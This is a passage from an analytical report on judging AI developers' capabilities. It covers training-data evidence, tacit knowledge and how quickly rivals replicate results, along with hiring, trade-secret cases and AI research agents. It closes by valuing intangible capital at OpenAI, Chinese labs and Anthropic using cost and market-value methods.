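The most informative evidence a developer could supply is a comparison between two models with the same design and compute, one trained on the developer's new data and the other on a well-known public dataset. The comparison should cover at least two model sizes, because a gain that shrinks as models get larger will probably be small at the frontier. The tests should include some that the people who chose the data had never seen.

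The total number of training tokens is of little use without the number of distinct ones. Two models trained on 20 trillion tokens have the same compute per parameter, even if one was trained on 20 trillion distinct tokens and the other on the same 1 trillion tokens twenty times. If Muennighoff and colleagues' result holds at that scale, most of the second model's later passes improved it little, and it is less capable than one would expect from its training compute.

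To assess a developer's use of synthetic data, a reader should find out which models wrote it, when in training it was used, and how much compute it took to generate. Its share of all training tokens can be a badly misleading measure of its effect. The 4 billion tokens used to train Qwen2.5-32B to reason like R1 amount to about 0.02% of the text it had already been trained on. Whether a law should add the teacher model's compute to the student's is a separate question, but answering it for a particular model requires knowing which model was the teacher.

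Questions about training data should also cover the tasks used in reinforcement learning. A description of the text a company collected won't reveal that it also built or bought thousands of exercises in finding software flaws, for example. The number of tasks in each field, who made them, and how the company checked the results would show which abilities it was trying to produce.

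## Tacit knowledge and organisational skill

A developer can give a regulator a list of its training data, but it can't list the things its engineers can do but can't explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald Mackenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Their definition includes things a team could write down but never has.

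### How sociologists detect it

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge by tracing how the skill of building a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser, reached Britain. A Canadian defence laboratory first got the laser working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or transfers of staff. Four of the twelve main links through which the skill spread were long-term moves of people.

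People could follow a correct circuit diagram and still build a version of the laser that didn't work. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. Other details mattered less than the instructions implied. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the curves the inventors specified, while an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail with complete success.

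Some of what the papers left out was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this concealed knowledge and distinguishes it from four kinds that people fail to pass on even when they want to:

- The expert doesn't realise that a detail needs mentioning, and the learner doesn't know to ask.
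- Someone has to point at the thing, because words and pictures don't convey it.
- The expert has a habit that matters, but neither side knows that it matters.
- The skill resembles speaking a native language, which people do without knowing the rules they follow.

AI companies conceal a great deal that they could easily write down, so an outsider who fails to copy their work can't tell whether the missing knowledge was secret or tacit.

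The 2000 paper describes a measurement that nobody repeated outside Moscow for two decades. Physicists there had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 4 × 10^8. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 5 × 10^7, and some doubted the result. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q above 10^8. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Much of what the team had learned was patience, along with habits such as accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs so they could do more of them.

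Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describe the same problem in nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviets spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so their lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the four years.

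In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, whose first two tests failed even though it had all the documents of the original laboratory. Its designers were also trying new designs and materials, which would have been risky for anyone. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

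### A test for AI

These studies imply a test of how much contact with experienced people contributes. A competent group gets the published description and adequate equipment, but has no contact with anyone who has done the work. An observer records whether the group succeeds and how long it takes, then measures contact's contribution as the difference between that time and the time taken by a similar group that does have contact. Knowing how long an experienced team takes to repeat the work also helps, because some tasks are slow for everybody.

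This test is seldom clean in AI because companies publish little, researchers constantly move between them, and the group trying to copy a result often has far fewer chips. Success is therefore more informative than failure. If outsiders quickly match a result without even a description of it, tacit knowledge can't have been much of a barrier, but if they don't, the reason may be secrecy or a shortage of compute.

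The academic team's copy of AlphaFold 2, built in seven months, is the best-documented case. When DeepMind's model won a protein-structure prediction contest in late 2020, outsiders knew the network's general design but not its exact architecture or training method. The team released its version, RoseTTAFold, on the day DeepMind published the details. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one. The team came from one of the leading protein-modelling laboratories, which already had plenty of relevant tacit knowledge.

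AlphaFold 3 comes closer to the sociologists' test, because DeepMind published a detailed paper in May 2024 but at first withheld the code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model that September, and researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November.

Reasoning models spread just as fast, although other developers had less information to work from. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that the model had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, but not how the training worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its figure for R1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. These gaps slightly understate how far behind the other developers were, since OpenAI had probably finished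 o1 well before announcing it.

| Result | What the followers had | Time taken | How close they came |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plutonium bomb | Sketch, measurements, detailed description | 4 years | Working copy |
| Q of sapphire | Papers, then visits | About 20 years, the last of them with visits | Above 10^8, against up to 4 × 10^8 |
| GPT-3 (Meta's OPT-175B) | Detailed paper | 23 months | Roughly equal |
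| AlphaFold 2 | General design | 7 months | 80.3% against 90.2% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Detailed paper, no code | 4–6 months | Roughly equal |
| o1 (DeepSeek's R1) | Announcement | 4 months | Roughly equal |

The replication time for GPT-3 is misleading because it includes the period before Meta tried to replicate the model. Meta's successful training run took about two months. Replication time should be counted from the start of a serious attempt, but outsiders rarely know that date.

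### Logs of large training runs

Meta published the engineers' logbook for OPT-175B in 2022, and it remains one of the few public first-hand records of a large training run. According to the accompanying paper, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts on 992 chips in two months. The loss also spiked at times, and the engineers found they could usually recover by restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate.

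Google had the same problem in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back to roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the spike didn't recur. The data alone didn't explain the spikes, because the same batches caused none when the team trained the model on them from a different starting point. Like the laser builders, Google had a remedy it couldn't fully explain, but any other team could use it once Google had published it.

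By 2024 Meta had automated much of this work. In its Llama 3 paper, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Only three needed significant manual work, far fewer than for OPT-175B, even though Llama 3 used more than sixteen times as many chips.

Dennis describes a similar change in biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. In the same way, software seems to be replacing the skill of keeping a training run going, although a company without Meta's software would still have to build its own or hire people who can.

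Logs are hard to use for comparing companies. A run with few restarts may reflect skilled engineers or a cautious design that was unlikely to fail. Companies also choose which logs to publish.

### Well-funded teams with disappointing models

If tacit skill matters, some teams with plenty of compute should do worse than their compute predicts. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, is a useful example because its figures are public. By the usual formula, training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about four and a half times as much as Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored only about two points higher on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. But Falcon's training text was mostly filtered web pages, so its data may explain the weak result.

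Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably also inefficient for their size, and guesses the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. The compute figures for all three models are estimates, so the comparison is weaker than the one for Falcon.

Meta's difficulties after Llama 3 are harder to attribute to inexperience. It had one of the best-documented training operations in the world, yet Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version. Keeping a cluster running is evidently a different skill from deciding what to train on it. The 41-fold spread in efficiency between one company's models also suggests that skill, or luck, belongs to particular projects at least as much as to the company.

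### Following the people

Tacit knowledge moves with people, so hiring offers another way to measure it. Pay is the easiest part of hiring to observe. Epoch AI found a twofold gap in junior researchers' pay between DeepSeek and the leading American companies, but junior researchers have the least experience of large runs, so the gap mostly reflects competition for talent. A better measure would be how much more a company pays someone who has worked on a frontier run than an equally able person who hasn't, but no public data show this.

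Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 was something close to an experiment. The company set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including contributors to o1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said its rebuilt training methods could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute.

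The whole industry improved during that year, so the new team can't take credit for the full tenfold gain. Industry-wide progress leaves about fourfold unexplained at the 2.5-fold yearly rate from the older regression, and less than twofold at the 6-fold rate from recent benchmarks. Either remainder could come from the new hires, better data, more experiments, or Meta adopting methods that were already common elsewhere, which is much of what one would expect experienced hires to bring. The episode fits the view that a company can buy skill and use it within a year, but it is one case and the efficiency figure is Meta's own.

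Microsoft's attempt looked less successful at first. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built its own large models, and paid to license Inflection's technology. Seventeen months later it previewed MAI-1, a model trained on about 15,000 chips, which entered in thirteenth place in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train, so the result is weak evidence of the team's ability.

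Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in 2025. In each case the buyer licensed the technology and also hired the leading researchers. The licence alone would have been enough if the buyer had needed only the documents and code. Britain's competition authority similarly decided, in reviewing the Inflection deal, that a team and its know-how could count as a business under merger law, though it cleared the deal. But these deals are also quicker than a full takeover, may avoid some merger reviews and can weaken a rival, so their prices are a poor guide to the value of the skill alone.

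### Trade-secret cases

Court cases give a rare view of what companies think is worth protecting. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

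In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In October the United States sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding was by then appealing his conviction.

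The conviction does not show that anyone could have built Google's system from the documents Ding took. The Soviet experience with Fuchs's description suggests that a team with only the 2,000 pages would have struggled. But Ding had worked at Google for over four years and could have supplied some of what the pages left out. An engineer who leaves with documents is therefore a greater risk than an engineer who leaves without them or the documents alone.

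xAI's suit against OpenAI concerned the movement of people more directly. It claimed in September 2025 that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, finally, on 15 June. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

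In *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that the judge saw at most passive receipt of information, which the federal trade-secrets statute doesn't forbid. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets a few days earlier.

Neither case measures how much tacit knowledge moves between companies. A court asks whether someone improperly took identifiable secrets. California, where several leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer can therefore usually take years of experience to a rival lawfully, without creating a court record. A rise in lawsuits may only mean that companies have become more hostile to each other.

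### Is it enough to know that something is possible?

Rivals followed o1 quickly, which suggests that the most valuable information was that the approach worked. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone had broken it. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers similarly told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it."

In the sapphire case, though, the Glasgow team was convinced of the Moscow result within days of its first visit but still failed to reproduce it for about a year. Its confidence gave it a reason to keep trying, but it needed the Russian physicist's help to succeed. DeepSeek was in a better position when o1 appeared, because it had already developed its own reinforcement learning methods and trained a strong base model. News that something is possible seems to help most when a group already has nearly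 all the skill it needs.

The speed of the American followers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test requires followers who are cut off from contact, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly hire from one another. DeepSeek is a better test of learning at a distance, and it still took only four months.

Persistent gaps between companies are the main evidence on the other side, since a follower should eventually catch up if skill spread freely. But the leaders also have more compute and keep improving, so a steady lag could exist even if every team were equally skilled. The usual lag of three to eight months is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay that tacit knowledge causes for the strongest followers, far less than for the bomb or the sapphire measurement. The delay could be much longer for a company or government with no experienced team. The replication times above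 provide almost no evidence about that case because every successful group was already expert.

### What AI agents change

Part of an engineer's tacit skill is a feel for which settings will work, and agents can replace some of that by testing many options. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. In about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but the agent found mistakes he had missed.

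The method depends on experiments that need little compute. Nobody can repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP 700 times, so someone still has to judge which results from small models will hold for a large one. Nuclear weapon designers have long faced this problem. Their simulation programs run to as many as a million lines, yet the designers insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that the programs didn't remove the need for human judgement. Dennis reports that 10 to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the programs rather than a particular weapon. AI agents may eventually make such judgements better than people do, but they too would need some large runs to learn from.

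The replication test also works on agents. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper without the original code. On a small set of papers, OpenAI's o1 earned 26.6% of the marks, while people with doctoral training in the field reached 41.4% after 48 hours. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are only a baseline. Comparing current agents' scores with and without the original researchers' notes would show how much unwritten knowledge the agents still lack.

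Agents could narrow or widen the gap between companies. Anyone who can rent a good agent gets some of the skill it has absorbed, which helps newcomers most. But Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more of the best models on their own research. In April 2026 it judged the resulting gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years. Frontier companies can also use new models internally before selling them.

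Agents also leave a written record of every change they try and the result. As they take over more experiments, a company's know-how will increasingly be in files instead of people's heads. That would make the know-how easier to show to an assessor and much easier to steal.

### What an assessor can observe

| Indicator | What it may show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a result | Whether the skill spreads easily | Secrecy, too few chips or a late start also cause delay |
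| Performance compared with models of similar compute and date | Skill in design, data and execution | Compute figures are often estimates, and distillation looks like skill |
| Restarts and lost time in training logs | Skill in running large clusters | Cautious runs look better than ambitious ones |
| Moves of experienced staff | Where skill is going | Job titles don't show who did the work, and a team may do worse in a new company |
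| Pay | What employers think skill is worth | It also reflects bidding wars and local salaries |
| Deals that combine a licence with hiring | That documents alone weren't enough | The buyer may want speed, or to weaken a rival |
| Trade-secret cases | Which documents companies value | Most skill moves lawfully and never reaches a court |
| Share of experiments that agents run | How far skill has moved into software | Hundreds of trivial experiments can count for more than one good one |

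Most of these can be observed from outside, but an assessor with access to the company can ask for more direct evidence. Collins proposed that scientific papers state how many attempts an experiment took before it first worked, and how hard it remains to repeat. A developer could report the same for a training run, including the failed runs before it. It could also say whether a team with none of the original members has repeated the work from the company's own documents and software. If such a team has succeeded, the skill no longer depends on particular people, and losing them would set the company back much less.

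## Valuing an AI company's intangible capital

Most of a company's know-how is missing from its balance sheet. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost of the year it occurs, like rent. A company that spends $1 billion finding a better training method therefore records no asset, although it would record one if it bought the same method. To value know-how that a company developed itself, economists add up its past spending, subtract its other assets from its market value, measure its skilled staff, or look at what buyers have paid for similar companies.

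### How know-how differs from a machine

*The Economics of Intangible Capital* (2022), by Nicolas Crouzet, Janice Eberly, Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou, starts from the observation that an intangible asset must be stored in something, such as a person's memory, a document or a computer program. Where it is stored affects how widely a company can use it and how easily the company can lose it. If only one engineer knows how to rescue a failing training run, she can rescue one run at a time, and the company loses the knowledge when she leaves. If she turns it into software, every team can use it at once, but anyone who copies the file can use it too.

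A company can use the same know-how in many training runs (economists call such an asset non-rival), so the cost of creating that know-how is a poor guide to its value. A method that cuts training costs by 10% saves $7 million on a $70 million run and $700 million on $7 billion of runs, however much the company spent to find it. The company may not keep all of that gain, because rivals copy some of the knowledge and key employees can demand a share of its value as pay.

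### Adding up past spending

Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel developed the standard cost method. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), they counted business spending on software, research, design, brands, training and organisation as investment if it was likely to bring benefits for more than a year. They estimated that official American statistics for 2003 left out more than $3 trillion of intangible capital.

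The method keeps a running total, in which each year's spending joins whatever survives from earlier years:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ) × K_{t−1}

K_t is the stock of know-how at the end of year t, I_t is that year's investment, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock that loses its value each year. If δ is 15%, $100 million of research counts as $85 million after one year and about $72 million after two.

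Researchers can seldom observe δ directly. The traditional assumption for research is 15%, while Corrado and colleagues used 20%. *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, by Michael Ewens, Ryan Peters and Sean Wang, finds that a rate of about 33% best explains the prices buyers paid for companies. Know-how in AI may lose its value faster still. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months, based on judgement rather than measurement. That half-life implies a rate of 50% to 75% a year.

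| Intangible asset | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical research, US national accounts | 10% |
| Research, traditional assumption | 15% |
| Research, Corrado and colleagues | 20% |
| Research, Ewens and colleagues | About 33% |
| Software and databases, Corrado and colleagues | 33% |
| Training and organisation, Corrado and colleagues | 40% |
| Brands, Corrado and colleagues | 60% |
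| Lead on AI benchmarks, Rolfes | 50–75% |

The right depreciation rate depends on the purpose of the estimate. Know-how loses value for its owner when competitors catch up, because customers stop paying extra for it, but the method still works as well as before. Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data stopped being an advantage for DeepMind once everyone knew about it, yet a developer who applies it today still saves compute. An investor should therefore use a high rate. A regulator who wants to know what a company can build should use a lower one, which accounts only for methods that newer ones have replaced and skill lost when staff left.

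### OpenAI's know-how at cost

The cost method needs a figure for investment, which can come from the split between final training runs and other R&D compute. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the released models, dividing each model's FLOP by the operations a chip performs per hour in practice and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

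For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, working at a quarter of their top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed for prices between $1.50 and $3 and for pre-training at 15% to 35% of top speed, so the same run could cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They were least certain about MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, which they put at $5 million to $51 million, a wide range for a company that spent $141 million on R&D compute in the whole year.

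OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. We assume that the remaining $4.5 billion or so was all investment in know-how and data. This figure includes experiments that taught nobody anything and leaves out what engineers learned from final runs.

It also assumes that investment triples every year, in place of figures for earlier years. If this year's investment is I, last year's was I/3 and the year before's was I/9. After depreciation, each year contributes (1 − δ)/3 times as much as the year after it. The whole series adds up to:

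K = I / (1 − (1 − δ)/3)

At 15% depreciation, the stock is $4.5 billion / 0.717, or about $6.3 billion. At 60%, it is $4.5 billion / 0.867, or about $5.2 billion.

Quadrupling the depreciation rate from 15% to 60% lowers the result by only 17%, because most of the stock is new. Even at 15%, investment from 2024 makes up 72% of the stock. If OpenAI had invested $4.5 billion every year for a long time, the stock would equal annual investment divided by the depreciation rate (I/δ), which is $30 billion at 15% and $7.5 billion at 60%. The choice of rate will therefore matter much more once spending levels off.

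Tripling is close to the growth companies have reported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold rise. Anthropic's bill rose 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. At 2.4-fold growth instead of threefold, OpenAI's stock for 2024 would be $5.4 billion to $7.0 billion. If OpenAI split its 2025 bill in the same proportions as its 2024 bill, the stock reached $13 billion to $16 billion by the end of 2025.

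The same assumptions give much smaller stocks for the two Chinese companies:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Investment in know-how | Stock at 15% | Stock at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | $264 million | $219 million |
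| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | $152 million | $126 million |

Z.ai's figure covers only computing that it bought from other companies, so it leaves out research on the company's own hardware.

Staff costs belong in the total too. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts them at $48 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $72 million for Z.ai in the first six, or $64 million and $144 million at an annual rate. Counting all of this as investment overstates know-how, since some staff work in sales or administration. Doing so raises MiniMax's stock to between $200 million and $242 million, and Z.ai's to between $385 million and $465 million. A similar proportional increase would put OpenAI's stock for 2024 at $8 billion to $11 billion, but OpenAI may well spend less on staff relative to compute.

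### Using skilled staff as a measure

In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2020), Prasanna Tambe, Lorin Hitt, Daniel Rock and Erik Brynjolfsson measured what they call digital capital, meaning the software, data, training and ways of working that a company needs before it can benefit from computers. They used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how much each American company spent on technology workers, then compared companies' market values with their physical assets and technology labour. If companies with an extra dollar of technology labour are worth several dollars more, the excess is a sign of digital capital that the accounts don't show. They found much of this capital concentrated in a small group of very valuable companies.

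Rock also estimated in *Engineering Value* that each additional engineer is associated with about $855,000 of additional market value. A company with 5,000 engineers would have about $4.3 billion of intangible value by that measure. The estimate is an average across many industries and mostly predates large language models, so it is probably a poor guide to a frontier developer, where one engineer may direct tens of millions of dollars of compute.

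AI agents further weaken the link between headcount and skill. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, cites a report that Anthropic's custom-chip team has 15 people and uses Claude for engineering and design work. A headcount would leave out whatever skill Claude adds to the team.

### Prices paid for companies and teams

When one company buys another, the buyer's accountants divide the price among the assets they can identify, such as technology, customer relationships and brand names. Any part of the price they can't assign becomes goodwill. In an ordinary takeover, the rules don't allow the buyer to list the staff as a separate asset, so the value of an experienced team ends up in goodwill together with any overpayment.

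Deals that combine a licence with hiring come closer to putting a price on know-how. Press reports put the payments in three such deals at about $650 million for Inflection, which had about 70 staff (roughly $9 million a person), $2.4 billion for Windsurf, which brought Google about 40 people (roughly $60 million each), and $2.7 billion for Character.AI, which brought Google about 30 (roughly $90 million each).

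A tenfold spread among three deals suggests that the price depends heavily on circumstances. Much of the money went to the start-ups' investors, and each buyer had to outbid rivals. Acquisition prices also come from an unusual sample, because the companies with the most valuable know-how seldom need to sell.

### Data as an asset

National statisticians mostly value data at the cost of producing it. In 2019, Statistics Canada estimated what people in certain occupations were paid for the time they spent producing and analysing data, then added overheads. It put the country's stock of data, databases and data science at C$157 billion to C$218 billion for 2018. The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts also treats data as an asset that statisticians should value at cost.

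Only some kinds of data have market prices. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. A price like that partly reflects bargaining and the risk of a lawsuit. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, is free to download, but a developer without it would have to do a lot of filtering.

The compute that a dataset saves is a more meaningful measure for a developer. Suppose better data has a compute-equivalent gain of three, the upper limit that Gundlach and colleagues gave for data selection. A run that costs $70 million with the new data would have cost $210 million with the old data, so the new data saves $140 million. The developer can reuse the data, so ten such runs would save $1.4 billion. This estimate holds only if the gain doesn't shrink at that scale and the developer would otherwise have paid for the larger runs.

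Different kinds of data also depreciate at different rates. Most web text loses value slowly, but a set of reinforcement learning tasks can lose its value within months, because a model learns little from a task it already solves every time.

### What is left of Anthropic's market value

The market-value method takes what investors would pay for a whole company and subtracts the assets they could price separately:

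intangible capital = value of shares + debt − physical assets − financial assets

Robert Hall used this reasoning in *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation* (2001) to infer how much intangible capital American companies had built up. He assumed competitive markets, in which a company earns only the normal return on its capital. Without that assumption, the remainder also includes whatever else the calculation leaves out, as does the residual in a regression of benchmark scores.

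Anthropic is the first frontier AI developer for which outsiders can do this calculation properly. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026), this figure uses the offer price of $83 and is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that staff and others can still claim.

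| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All shares at $83 | 1,500 |
| Minus cash on 30 September | −95.6 |
| Minus short-term investments on 30 September | −36.3 |
| Minus money raised in the offering | −81.3 |
| Minus physical assets (assumed) | −5 |
| Left over | About 1,280 |

The figures for cash and investments come from Sacra's summary of the accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives a larger liquidity figure, $146.6 billion, but that includes an unused credit line, which isn't an asset.

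CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. Subtracting all of it removes slightly too much, because a little of the money went to existing shareholders. They were due to sell about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the debut.

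The $5 billion for physical assets is a guess, and probably too high. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity Anthropic uses. The calculation also assumes that no debt remains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the company's convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, as already converted in practice.

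The remainder changes with the share price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports an opening price of $111.50, which puts the remainder at $1.80 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a closing price of just over $97, which reduces it to about $1.53 trillion. The value of Anthropic's know-how almost certainly did not fall by $260 billion between the open and the close.

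### The same company at cost

Applying the cost method to Anthropic takes more guesswork. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs. If Anthropic used the same share of its R&D compute for final runs as OpenAI did, it invested $3.7 billion through compute that year, or $6.6 billion including all staff and other costs.

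The accounts for 2026 show $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, covering both research and serving customers. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If we apply that share to 2026 and again remove final runs, the investment is $10.3 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because serving customers now takes up a much larger share of the compute.

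Anthropic's other costs were $15.7 billion over the same nine months. They include $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These charges built no know-how, and without them the broad measure of investment is $23.9 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Compute only | With staff and other costs |
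|---|---|---|
| Investment in 2025 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Investment, January to September 2026 | 10.3 | 23.9 |
| Stock in September 2026 at 60% depreciation | 12 | 27 |
| Stock in September 2026 at 15% depreciation | 15 | 32 |

The estimate of the stock at the end of 2025 again assumes that investment had been tripling every year. Growth since then looks faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times its level a year earlier.

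The market-value method therefore gives a figure 40 to 107 times as high as the cost method. Different assumptions about depreciation or final runs can't close this gap. Anthropic's operating costs from the start of 2025 to September 2026, including the cost of serving customers, add up to about $44 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone into know-how and none of it had depreciated, the market figure would still be 29 times as high.

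### Why the two figures are so far apart

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, whereas the cost method counts only past spending. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached a yearly rate of $80 billion by the end of October. At the third quarter's adjusted operating margin of 15%, that is $12 billion of profit a year, and investors valued the company at 125 times that. Most of the price must therefore reflect expected growth, including sales of models Anthropic hasn't trained yet.

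These expectations can change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in late May. Excluding the $65 billion of new money included in the second figure, the company's value rose by about $520 billion in three and a half months. Its operating costs for the first half of the year were $17 billion. Anthropic's researchers surely learned a lot in that time, but the larger change was in sales, which grew by 144% in the second quarter.

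Some of the expected profit comes from market power. Rolfes argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months but that customers' switching costs last longer. A bank that has built its software around Claude may stay even after a rival's model becomes slightly better. Crouzet and Eberly, in *Rents and Intangible Capital* (2023), split the gap between companies' market value and their physical capital into parts due to intangibles, profits above the normal return, and the two together. Anthropic's history is too short for a convincing split of this kind.

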